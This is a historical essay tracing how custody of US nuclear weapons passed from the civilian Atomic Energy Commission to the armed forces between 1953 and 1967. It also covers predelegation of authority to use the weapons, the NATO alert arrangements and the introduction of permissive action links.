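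In May, Lay (1953), the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reported in a memorandum to Eisenhower that the acting secretaries of State and Defense recommended transferring all completed weapons. They wanted the government to time the transfer carefully to reduce its psychological effect at home and abroad. Dean dissented. The Council planned to discuss the question on 11 May but postponed the meeting.

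### Eisenhower's approval of June 1953

The Joint Chiefs had meanwhile made a narrower request. On 8 May they recommended sending nuclear components to join the assemblies already overseas, but only where the United States could decide on its own to do so. The State Department and the Commission agreed, and Eisenhower approved the transfer on 20 June 1953.

He attached two conditions. The number of nuclear components at each location could not exceed the number of assemblies there, and each location had to have adequate inspection procedures in place before the components arrived. Only Guam and the carriers qualified. Britain had received nonnuclear assemblies in 1950, but the Defense Department had no authority to store complete weapons there until April 1954.

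The Joint Chiefs were now asking for much the same thing they had refused from the Commission two years earlier. The Department of Defense history says that the idea "evidently was now timely".

Eisenhower's order went further than Truman's of April 1951, which had released nine bombs to a named officer during a crisis. Eisenhower set a general rule for a class of places, although he did not give the Defense Department the whole stockpile. The department now needed a regular system for looking after complete weapons.

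In a directive of 16 October 1953, the Secretary of Defense made the chief of the Special Weapons Project responsible for knowing at all times the location and condition of every atomic weapon in the Department's custody. The Army, Navy and Air Force were to guard and maintain the weapons at the operational sites they ran. The Project was to do the same at the national storage sites, where most of the weapons still belonged to the Commission.

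## From shared custody to full military custody, 1955–1967

In the summer of 1954 the armed forces held 167 of the country's 1,630 nuclear weapons, and the Commission held the rest. That September the Joint Chiefs asked for storage at 22 American bomber bases, so that crews would have their weapons nearby. Ten naval bases, 21 sites for Nike anti-aircraft missiles and 35 fighter bases were to follow. Officials called moving weapons out of central storage "dispersal".

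Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson took the plan to Eisenhower in December and also asked for custody of the dispersed weapons. According to the Department of Defense history, Wilson expected some alarm at home and abroad when so many weapons passed to the military. He thought that careful scheduling could limit the alarm and that it did not justify a lower state of readiness. Eisenhower approved the plan.

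Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, had suggested that the Commission keep custody of the dispersed weapons because the military's requests would give the military about half the stockpile, but the Commission came to agree with Wilson. The Commission gave this account in a short history of custody that it prepared for the Kennedy White House in 1961. Sam Belk, a presidential aide, passed the history on to the national security adviser (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

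### The 600-kiloton rule

In June 1955 the Joint Chiefs proposed dispersing about three-quarters of the stockpile, including hydrogen bombs. Their commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, when bringing up more would be hard. Dispersed weapons would also be harder for an enemy to destroy.

The Commission opposed giving the military hydrogen bombs. On 29 August (20 August according to the Commission's history), Eisenhower divided custody by yield. The armed forces could have custody of dispersed weapons up to 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Weapons above 600 kilotons could go to the same bases and ships, but the Commission would keep custody of them.

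Truman had divided custody by component, but Eisenhower's rule applied to weapons already beside the aircraft meant to drop them, so civilians would have to work on military bases and at sea.

Eisenhower explained his purpose in the summer of 1958, when John McCone, Strauss's successor, asked him about ending the rule. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* reproduces the notes of his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster. Eisenhower recalled a danger that "some military man, acting without civil restraint" might use the weapons in a way that started a war. He said officers already had authority to respond to an attack with smaller weapons, but the large ones were for "great retaliatory action", which officers should not authorise. He was also thinking of how much the country might worry about what military men could do.

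So Eisenhower, like Truman, regarded custody as a safeguard on use. Unlike Truman, he thought the safeguard necessary only for the largest weapons.

### Civilian custodians on military bases

The Commission and the Defense Department had no experience with such an arrangement, and on 6 September 1955 they agreed on interim procedures. The Commission sent a small detachment of custodians to each base, where they kept the capsules for the high-yield bombs in a building or compartment under the Commission's control. Nobody could put a live capsule into a bomb unless a custodian approved and was present. A custodian also accompanied each capsule that travelled between a Commission facility and a base.

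The rules for the rest of the bomb were looser. Some high-yield weapons had fissile material outside the capsule, and the Commission had custody of those parts too, but base crews could take them out for inspection, maintenance and readiness exercises. Combat aircraft could carry them without a civilian on board, and a senior commander who decided his command faced an emergency could have them loaded into bomb bays. Under the agreement, none of this counted as a transfer of custody, and the custodians were to make whatever periodic checks were feasible.

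The custodians also depended heavily on their military hosts. The Commission had to use military communications to reach most of them, and its inspectors needed Defense Department clearance before visiting.

Still, the arrangement made it harder for an officer to act alone, because a custodian could refuse to release a capsule. A handful of civilians could not have held out against a commander who was prepared to use force, but he would have had to disobey unmistakably and in front of witnesses.

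### The practice alert and automatic transfer

In a war, the Commission was supposed to give up custody quickly. It estimated that the order could reach the storage sites in twelve minutes. The Pentagon doubted this, and a practice alert in June 1955 bore out its doubts. In a joint letter to Eisenhower on 23 March 1956, the Department of Defense (1956) and the Commission reported that the exercise had shown a risk of serious delay in authorising transfers and notifying the sites, even when no attack had disrupted the responsible officials' work.

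They proposed three procedures. In normal peacetime, the President would continue to approve transfers by memorandum. In urgent cases, the Secretary of Defense could request a transfer by telephone, and the President could approve it the same way. In a "defense emergency", every finished weapon in the Commission's custody would pass to the military automatically. The letter assured Eisenhower that a transfer "does not in any way imply authority to use the weapons".

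Eisenhower approved on 4 April. A month later officials signed the Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956), to be implemented from 1 July. Any of three events would create a defense emergency:

- A major attack by the Soviet Union, China or their allies on American forces overseas or on allied forces anywhere.
- An open attack of any kind on the United States.
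- An air defence alert, which could be as little as a "yellow" warning, declared or confirmed by the head of the Continental Air Defense Command.

Seven other senior commanders, among them the head of the Strategic Air Command, could confirm an attack and so declare an emergency. The military commander at each storage site would then sign a certificate containing a secret code word, which the Commission had given its custodians in advance. On receiving the certificate, the custodian had to release everything at once. The President and the Commission's chairman would get an immediate report that the transfer had begun. The weapons were to go back to the Commission after the emergency, but the senior commanders could decide when it was over.

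Air defence alerts did not need the code word, because the Defense Department thought it would interfere with established warning procedures. During these alerts, a custodian had only the local commander's signature to rely on, and he would probably have needed a military telephone line to check it.

This arrangement was a long way from Truman's insistence on a specific order. It probably remained within the letter of the law, since the Act let the President direct deliveries "from time to time" and did not forbid him to give the direction in advance. But a general responding to a mistaken radar report could now have ended civilian custody of the entire stockpile before the President heard of it. The military would still have needed authority to use the weapons. (Eisenhower gave some of that in advance too, for air defence.)

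### Officers as the Commission's custodians

The Pentagon was still unhappy with the day-to-day custody arrangements. In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs complained that the Commission was causing trouble by insisting on physical custody of high-yield weapons. Wilson took up their case in a letter to Strauss on 21 April. He thought dual custody served no real purpose and should end as soon as practicable, but he understood that the Commission felt strongly about it, so he asked for changes to the procedures instead.

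One of Wilson's complaints concerned the device that moved the capsule into position during flight in high-yield bombs of that period. The ground crew had to put the capsule into this device before loading the bomb. If a commander loaded bombs without capsules on an early warning, the crews would have to unload them to insert the capsules when the President's order came. If he sent the aircraft away to save them from an attack on the base, they would be carrying incomplete bombs and would have to land before they could strike. Wilson wanted commanders to be able to load complete weapons when they had warning of a possible attack or evidence of imminent sabotage, even without a national alert.

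Wilson also wanted the civilians off the ships, because a civilian employee of the Commission, "however well disguised by a cover plan", might reveal to an enemy what a ship was carrying. He suggested that the Commission appoint the ship's commander as its agent, as aircraft commanders already were for some weapon parts. He argued that an officer would obey the Commission's restrictions on handling weapons as readily as a civilian would.

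The Atomic Energy Commission agreed on 4 June 1956 to withdraw its civilians from warships, ammunition ships, and the vehicles and aircraft that carried weapons between sites. A "designated Atomic Energy Commission military representative" took over their duties. On 2 February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, the Commission and the Defense Department extended this arrangement to every dispersed location with high-yield weapons. The commanding officer of a bomber base, who was responsible to the Air Force for keeping his bombers ready to attack, was now also responsible to the Commission for withholding the bombs.

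Wilson's argument was reasonable if custody meant only looking after weapons and following instructions. Officers had been doing most of that work since 1949. But the argument missed the rule's purpose, as Eisenhower later described it to McCone, which was to restrain an officer who might act on his own. Such an officer could hardly be relied on to restrain himself. All that remained of civilian custody was a legal distinction and a separate line of reporting to Washington.

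James Ramey, who worked for the Joint Committee, wrote in 1960 that "certain 'fictions'" had grown up between the Commission and the Defense Department about who was responsible for custody (Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*). In the history that Belk forwarded, the Commission treated the spring of 1956 as the end of any concerted effort to invoke the principle of civilian control.

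### Sealed pits, missiles and minutes

While the two agencies bargained over capsules, weapon designers were replacing capsule designs with sealed-pit weapons, which had the fissile material built in. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the first generation of capsule weapons to 1945 to 1956. By early 1959 Eisenhower was setting aside sealed-pit weapons for air defence and attacking submarines.

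When a bomb had a removable nuclear capsule, a civilian custodian could lock up the capsule while the military prepared the rest of the weapon. A sealed-pit weapon had no removable capsule, so the custodian had to either store the whole weapon separately, which kept the crew from loading it, or let the crew load it and give up control of the nuclear material.

Missiles made the difficulty worse. A bomber crew could collect a bomb from a store, though this took time, but a long-range missile had to have its warhead already attached to be useful at short notice. The Department of Defense history gives this as a main reason for the final transfer. By the 1960s, Titan and Minuteman missiles in underground silos, Polaris missiles in submarines and Pershing missiles on their launchers all carried warheads, and alert aircraft were loaded with bombs. The time for operational decisions had fallen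 from hours to minutes. Wainstein and colleagues describe how the Strategic Air Command put a growing part of its force on fifteen-minute alert between 1954 and 1960. The Commission's twelve minutes for passing on an order would have used up most of that time.

The President and the Bomb attributes the end of separate custody to both the sealed pit and the belief that the country had to be able to mobilise its weapons very fast. The order of events suggests that the need for speed did more to weaken separate custody at first. The Commission accepted automatic transfer and military custodians in 1956, while it was still guarding capsules. Eisenhower's directives of 1959 still listed nuclear components separately from complete weapons, so there were still capsules to withhold. Sealed-pit designs then made it very hard to return to separate custody.

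Some kinds of divided possession were still possible with sealed-pit weapons. Such a weapon could have a removable arming plug, without which it would not detonate, and American custodians held the plugs for some weapons that supported allied forces. A similar arrangement was still in use in the United States in January 1969. National Guard crews manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, but they were not employees of the Defense Department and could not have custody of nuclear warheads. A separate detachment at each site therefore controlled access to the plug. In principle the Commission's civilians could have held such plugs too, but the same objection about time would have applied.

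### The directive of 26 February 1959

Between May and September 1958, Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made several proposals to the Commission for ending the 600-kiloton rule. When McCone raised the question with Eisenhower that summer, he said the Commission had no objection if the President preferred a transfer, but that Senator Hickenlooper and others thought a transfer raised a question of civilian responsibility. Eisenhower gave his reasons for the rule but did not insist on keeping it, and asked McCone to consult the State Department.

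By then the rule did little to prevent what Eisenhower feared, because military officers had been the Commission's custodians at all the bases for more than a year. On 3 January 1959 he approved the transfer of every dispersed weapon, whatever its yield. In February the Commission informed the Joint Committee, and the two agencies told Eisenhower that they had made the necessary arrangements. On 26 February he ordered the Commission to hand over the high-yield weapons. The Commission kept only a reserve for the Joint Chiefs in central storage.

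Eisenhower still paid attention to the numbers, and he personally reviewed and signed each year's dispersal authorisation. To keep the numbers secret, his staff left them out of the letters, and Goodpaster kept a separate sheet showing which number belonged in which sentence.

Censors removed the yearly numbers of weapons in civilian and military custody from the released copy of the Department of Defense history, but left the totals. Wainstein and colleagues give both numbers for the years to 1959, and they add up to those totals except in 1950. The 1950 figure is hard to read in the surviving copies of both works, but is most likely 298. The entry for 1961 comes from The President and the Bomb, and the last two entries come from the Department of Defense history.

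| Year (30 June unless stated) | Commission | Armed forces | Total | Military share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 169 | 0% |
| 1950 | 298 (probable) | 0 | 298 (probable) | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 832 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 2,280 | 34% |
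| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 3,620 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 12,305 | 68% |
| January 1961 | – | – | over 18,000 | about 90% |
| 1966 (planned) | about 1,800 | about 28,000 | about 30,000 | about 94% |
| 1967 | 0 | 31,723 | 31,723 | 100% |

According to the Department of Defense history, about 82 per cent of the stockpile had been transferred by the time of the 1959 directive, but the table gives 68 per cent for that June. The higher figure may include weapons that Eisenhower had authorised for transfer but the Commission had not yet delivered. The military's share may also have fallen again during the spring, because the stockpile grew by nearly 5,000 weapons that year and new ones went to the Commission first.

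The table also overstates the Commission's control in 1957 and 1958, since the Commission's column presumably includes the high-yield weapons that officers were holding in its name. But the Commission's share fell mostly because the stockpile grew quickly. The Commission had more weapons in 1959 than the whole country had owned in 1956.

The services wanted many more weapons. At Joint Committee hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. He estimated that one field army might use 423 warheads in a day of intense combat. Civilian custodians probably could not have kept track of so many weapons.

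### Holifield's warning

Arrangements with allied forces were the immediate cause of the most prominent public protest, which came a year after the directive. Under plans NATO adopted in December 1957, American troops would keep custody of nuclear weapons in Europe until war came, when allied crews would fire some of them. By 1960 the Defense Department had begun arranging for allied aircraft and missiles to stand ready with American warheads attached.

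The Joint Committee questioned officials about this in a closed hearing on 2 February 1960. According to Ramey, a New York newspaper had the story the next morning, and at a press conference that day Eisenhower discussed sharing nuclear weapons with the allies. On 9 February Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the committee, told the House, "I regret to say that there has been an erosion of civilian control." He blamed both a "gradual step-by-step surrender" to pressure from the military and the growing number and variety of weapons. He objected to what he saw as a campaign to persuade people that a nuclear weapon was just another weapon.

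In 1954 Holifield and Representative Melvin Price had warned that the military would steadily seek more control as it came to treat atomic weapons as conventional ones. They said they meant this as a reminder, not as criticism.

The committee's members disagreed about when the United States lost custody. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, thought custody became joint as soon as a weapon was loaded on an allied aircraft. Holifield accepted that an American guard could keep custody while the aircraft was on the ground, but not once it had taken off. He argued that the President had no constitutional authority to let that happen before hostilities began.

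The Defense Department answered that custody required enough control to prevent anyone from getting a weapon without authority, except by force. The physical possession this required depended on the weapon and the time available to prepare it. An allied unit that could expect several hours' warning would leave its warheads in storage, and an American would keep an essential part even after the crew had attached the warheads. Nike anti-aircraft missiles had to stand ready on their launchers, so Americans kept the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Removing a part from Thor and Jupiter missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from Europe, would have caused too much delay, so the United States relied on its agreement with the host government and on an American officer's control of the launch.

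The department's underlying argument was that allied forces could not help defend Europe in time unless they were about as ready as American ones. It gave readiness priority over strict custody, but would insist on removing a part whenever this could be done "without gross violation of the principle of military readiness".

This was a serious answer to how to guard a weapon that had to be ready in fifteen minutes. Holifield had already conceded much of it when he told the House that technological change had made the old procedures obsolete. He wanted the government to put the problem before Congress and the public and, if necessary, change the law. In arguing for readiness, the department did not explain why it had made the new arrangements without going to Congress and the public.

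The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the stronger case in its dispute with the Defense Department over information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the department, like the Atomic Energy Commission, to keep the committee fully and currently informed. In practice, Ramey wrote, the department reported only matters it considered significant, and only after it had made its final decision. The committee had to ask before it was officially told that an American and an allied officer each held a key for launching Thor and Jupiter missiles. After Holifield led an inspection tour of Europe late in 1960, the committee reported serious doubt that the alert procedures were lawful. It recommended several remedies, including coded locks on the weapons in Europe.

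The charge of surrender only partly fits the Commission's retreat. The military pressed for every transfer up to 1959, but elected presidents ordered them, and the Commission seldom resisted strongly after 1955. Congress could have limited the President's power to order weapons delivered to the military when it rewrote the Act in 1954, but it did not.

### The last 1,800 weapons

With so few weapons left to transfer, the agencies no longer needed the automatic procedure of 1956. Under a new memorandum, in force from 4 March 1960, only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order the transfer of the reserve after a defense emergency was declared. Regional commanders could no longer trigger the transfer on their own. The military could accept this tighter rule because it already had the weapons it would need in the first hours of a war.

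The Commission still feared that a weapon might explode by accident when crews used real ones in exercises, and it wanted them to practise with dummies. The Joint Chiefs replied that crews needed real weapons to stay ready, that the safety features were adequate, and that buying large numbers of dummies was unnecessary. On 26 November 1960 Eisenhower approved the Defense Department's proposal, which included a procedure for reporting to the Commission.

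As late as May 1961 the Commission seems to have wanted to keep what custody it had. Belk took that meaning from the history that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent to the White House, although he thought the Commission had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

When President Kennedy's administration considered its first dispersal plan, it still intended to hold back a substantial reserve, partly in the Commission's custody. But from the plan for fiscal year 1964 onwards, the armed forces received their authorised number first and the Commission kept the rest. The plan for mid-1966 left the Commission about 1,800 weapons, or 6 per cent of the stockpile, and the Defense Department could draw on up to 400 of these to replace weapons withdrawn for testing or modernisation.

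The Commission stored its weapons at eight Defense Department sites, where its staff duplicated the work of military personnel. On 11 July 1966 Seaborg proposed to Cyrus Vance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that the military take custody of every finished weapon. The Commission had concluded that keeping its last few weapons served no practical purpose. The transfer would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year.

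Vance's department agreed, but wanted to revise the two agencies' agreement on running the stockpile before anyone wrote to the President. The revision took the rest of the year. Officials had to settle where the Commission would hand over new weapons, because that determined who paid for transport and guards. The most contentious question was whether the letter to the President should summarise the Commission's remaining responsibilities for nuclear weapons. The Defense Department feared that a summary would establish the Commission's interpretation of earlier orders as doctrine. The Commission replied that leaving it out would imply that the department did not clearly understand those responsibilities. In the end the two agencies referred to the responsibilities without describing them.

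Seaborg sent the letter on 30 January 1967. Eleven days later President Lyndon Johnson directed the Commission to deliver the weapons, at times and places the two agencies would arrange. Seaborg signed the new stockpile agreement on 10 March and Vance on 20 March. The Commission's custodians then left the storage sites.

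## Controls on use after the military held the weapons

A president can control the use of nuclear weapons in two ways. He can give custody to someone other than the officers who would use them, so that an officer must first obtain a weapon, or he can let officers hold the weapons but control whether they are permitted or able to use them. The Commission's custody was the first kind of control. NSC-30, which reserved the decision on use to the President in 1948, controlled only permission, so on its own it relied on officers to obey.

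As the armed forces took custody of the weapons, presidents had to rely more on authorisation to control their use. Eisenhower loosened this control by giving some commanders permission in advance, a practice called predelegation. Kennedy left those permissions in force but ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, so that the people holding a weapon could not arm it without the code.

### Advance authority for air defence

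Predelegation began with air defence, where there was least time to ask the President. In August 1954 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of surprise attack. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), Killian's panel wanted air defence forces to have nuclear warheads and "advance authority" to fire them instantly. The panel saw little danger in this because the warheads were small and would explode high up, and their combined explosive power would be about that of one strategic weapon.

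*NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*, a paper of March 1956 reproduced in The President and the Bomb, let the President decide what authority to use nuclear weapons to give in advance. Eisenhower signed the authorisation for air defence on 18 April, two weeks after he had approved the automatic transfer of weapons to the military. A report of approaching bombers could then have led to nuclear explosions, as well as the end of civilian custody, before he heard of it.

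The first of the new weapons, the Genie rocket carried by interceptor aircraft, became operational on 1 January 1957. By the time Eisenhower left office, about a fifth of the country's warheads were for air defence, and the Wilson Center's *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era* puts the number deployed at over 3,500.

The authorisation was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge of the Continental Air Defense Command described it to a magazine in September 1957. He said that he needed the President's permission to fire an atomic rocket, but that the President had already given it. He would not have to wire Washington, he said, although he "probably would be on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". Few people noticed the interview until the New York Times cited it a year later.

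### The wider instructions of 1957 to 1959

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines that would let senior commanders use nuclear weapons in emergencies other than air defence. A draft from that February, "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons", described in *The President and the Bomb*, limited commanders to military targets and to the number and size of weapons they needed. It also required them to report to the President immediately afterwards.

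Turning the guidelines into orders took another two and a half years, during which Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording. The fullest account is *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), by William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive. At a meeting in June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to the allies, who might then restrict the use of American weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower thought secrecy would prevent this, since only six or seven commanders would read the instructions and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

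That December, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower insisted that these commanders must not pass the authority down, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant.

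The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), they could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a specific decision by the President or his successor. The attack had to be serious, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States, a major assault on large American forces abroad, or a nuclear attack on the country. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the President.

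The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* set two further conditions on the Strategic Air Command's use of the weapons. A nuclear attack on the United States had to be authenticated by procedures the President had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had to be impossible. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

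These limits were real but left a large gap. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had suddenly overrun American forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had kept the largest weapons from the military because he feared an officer might start a war, but the instructions allowed a few officers to turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

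Burr's explanation is that Eisenhower had great confidence in his senior commanders and did not expect Soviet leaders to make a decision that would destroy their own country. He was also preparing for the possibility that an attack on Washington would kill him. If only the president could order retaliation, an enemy might hope to prevent it by striking the capital first.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

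In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that, under the instructions, a "subordinate commander faced with a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

During the Cuban missile crisis, senior Defense Department officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only. They did not realise how completely the air defence plans depended on nuclear weapons, according to the historian Christopher Bright, whose findings the National Security Archive reports.

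Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the predelegation instructions, and Johnson did. Johnson understood them to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

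The clearest summary of the 1964 rules is by Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written for Johnson that September. It covers four emergencies:

| Emergency | Duty to contact the President | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
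| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that called for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

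Commanders therefore had the most freedom to use weapons that would explode far from cities. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces.

Johnson needed the summary because predelegation had become an election issue. Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, had been talking about it, and on 16 September Johnson said in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him that the speech was inaccurate and left him open to "the charge of deception". He advised Johnson to admit that instructions existed for some very specialised contingencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

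Johnson's claim was misleading but legally defensible. The President and the Bomb defines presidential authority so that a president can delegate it, provided that every authorised use can be traced back to him. An officer would have had Johnson's authority to fire only within the limits of the instructions. Predelegation therefore left presidential control legally intact, but in practice a general would have decided whether the conditions for use had been met, possibly with poor information and a few minutes to think.

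Presidents reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to themselves by policy, and they could also share it by policy. Congress had no part in this, although Truman's White House had announced in November 1950 that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb".

Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. Until then, if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to carry out a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. According to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, they were to do so even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. (Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union.) The new rules allowed a limited response against the country responsible and required commanders to answer a conventional attack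 with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs agreed to the change. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous".

### The inspection of NATO bases

Late in 1960, after the Joint Committee and the Defense Department had argued for months over the American weapons that allied crews would fire in a war, Holifield took a subcommittee to Europe to examine the situation firsthand.

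The inspectors found complete American weapons on allied aircraft waiting beside the runway, and American warheads already attached to allied missiles. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, had decided in January 1960 to put allied strike forces on this kind of alert, and the procedures took effect in July. According to the Department of Defense history, he allowed two aircraft per squadron to be ready to take off within fifteen minutes. An American custodian had to control the weapons until the supreme commander released them. For missiles that needed two keys to launch, American custody depended on one key, which the history calls a "thin thread."

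The committee accused the Defense and State departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 92 of the 1954 act barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon, and the committee seriously doubted that one custodian beside a loaded aircraft was enough to comply. The department had also described a different arrangement to Congress in 1958, when it was asking for more freedom to cooperate with the allies, testifying that the nuclear parts of bombs and warheads would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles.

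The committee also complained that the government had made numerous agreements with allies about nuclear weapons without submitting them to Congress, and that nobody had told the committee about the alert procedures until they were in effect.

The State and Defense Departments had made their case earlier that year, in answer to Senator Anderson. The Defense Department's test of custody was that nobody could take a weapon without using force. The State Department agreed that armed aircraft on the ground met this test, and added that the President had constitutional authority to let the aircraft take off once an enemy attack was imminent.

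Much of the disagreement was over the words "possession" and "custody." The 1954 act forbade foreign possession but did not mention custody. When Dulles promised American warheads to NATO in December 1957, he offered to keep them in American custody. The Defense Department then defined custody so that the United States could keep it even when a bomb was hanging under another country's aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of possession.

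The committee wanted the administration to put the problem to Congress and propose a change in the law if the procedures were to continue. It did not ask the government to end the alert. Its practical recommendations included better communications, protection for the weapons against rifle fire, and a coded lock on every weapon in NATO Europe.

Its report reached the White House early in 1961, as Kennedy's advisers were reviewing defence policy. According to the Department of Defense history, the Pentagon had won its battle for custody but "was soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons". In April Kennedy approved a policy of quickly securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. Local commanders were not to fire them, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the President or someone he had delegated it to. In May he stopped sending additional weapons for allied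 forces. He resumed in April 1962, but required his own approval for each further increase and ordered the Commission to produce the locks as soon as possible.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone supplies the code. Without the code, the crew can guard the weapon, maintain it and load it on an aircraft, but they cannot make it explode as designed.

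Kennedy settled how widely to install the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June. Attached to it was a study by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat.
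4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions had at least partly achieved the first of these. The fourth would need more development, because a thief with enough time might get round the lock. Engineers would have to make the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass it. He believed that the equipment then available would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. He left the legal question out of his review.

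The Commission proposed an electromechanical lock that worked only with a preset number for most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. Bombs that were hard to modify would temporarily have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The Commission left out the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon, because nobody had a suitable lock for it.

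Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those for American forces, and would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

Holifield's inspectors had reported that foreigners might get control of a weapon. Kennedy's order also covered American units, because he wanted to guard against unauthorised use by Americans too. It did not cover the bombers and long-range missiles kept in the United States by the Strategic Air Command, whose commander had Eisenhower's advance authority to retaliate.

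Wiesner addressed two reasons the armed forces had to be wary of the locks. The first was that hastily developed equipment might make the weapons less reliable. He answered that the devices were simple and that people by then generally agreed they would not do so. The second was that a weapon would be useless if the number to unlock it did not arrive. He regarded this as a problem of communications and management, since a headquarters that could send an order to fire could also send a number.

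Predelegation allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons if orders could not reach them, but an attack that cut off orders would also cut off the codes needed to unlock the weapons. The 1961 inspection report had asked for better NATO communications. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended the locks, but it worried that the government would put them in every weapon system before gaining experience with them. Holifield raised this concern with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, when the committee considered the funding request.

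In March 1963 the government gave the lock programme the highest national priority, according to *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* in The President and the Bomb. In June 1964 Johnson's annual authorisation for moving weapons overseas required those for American forces to follow Kennedy's policy on locks where it applied. Wiesner had also wanted engineers to build an improved electronic lock into all future weapons, so that a president would always have the option of using the lock.

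### The two-person rule and the holder of the code

The two-person rule is a simpler safeguard. It requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or the equipment that could fire it, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule makes it difficult for one disturbed or disloyal person to act, but it does not help if the whole crew acts together or obeys an unauthorised order from its commander. In those cases, a lock can still stop the crew if they do not have the code.

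The rule applies to the people who handle weapons, not to the President. "The President and the Bomb" notes that many people wrongly believe the Secretary of Defense must also agree before an order to use nuclear weapons is valid.

Coded locks had a great advantage over having custodians withhold the capsules, because a crew could keep the complete weapon ready but could not use it without the code. This largely removed the conflict between readiness and control, as long as the code could reach the crew.

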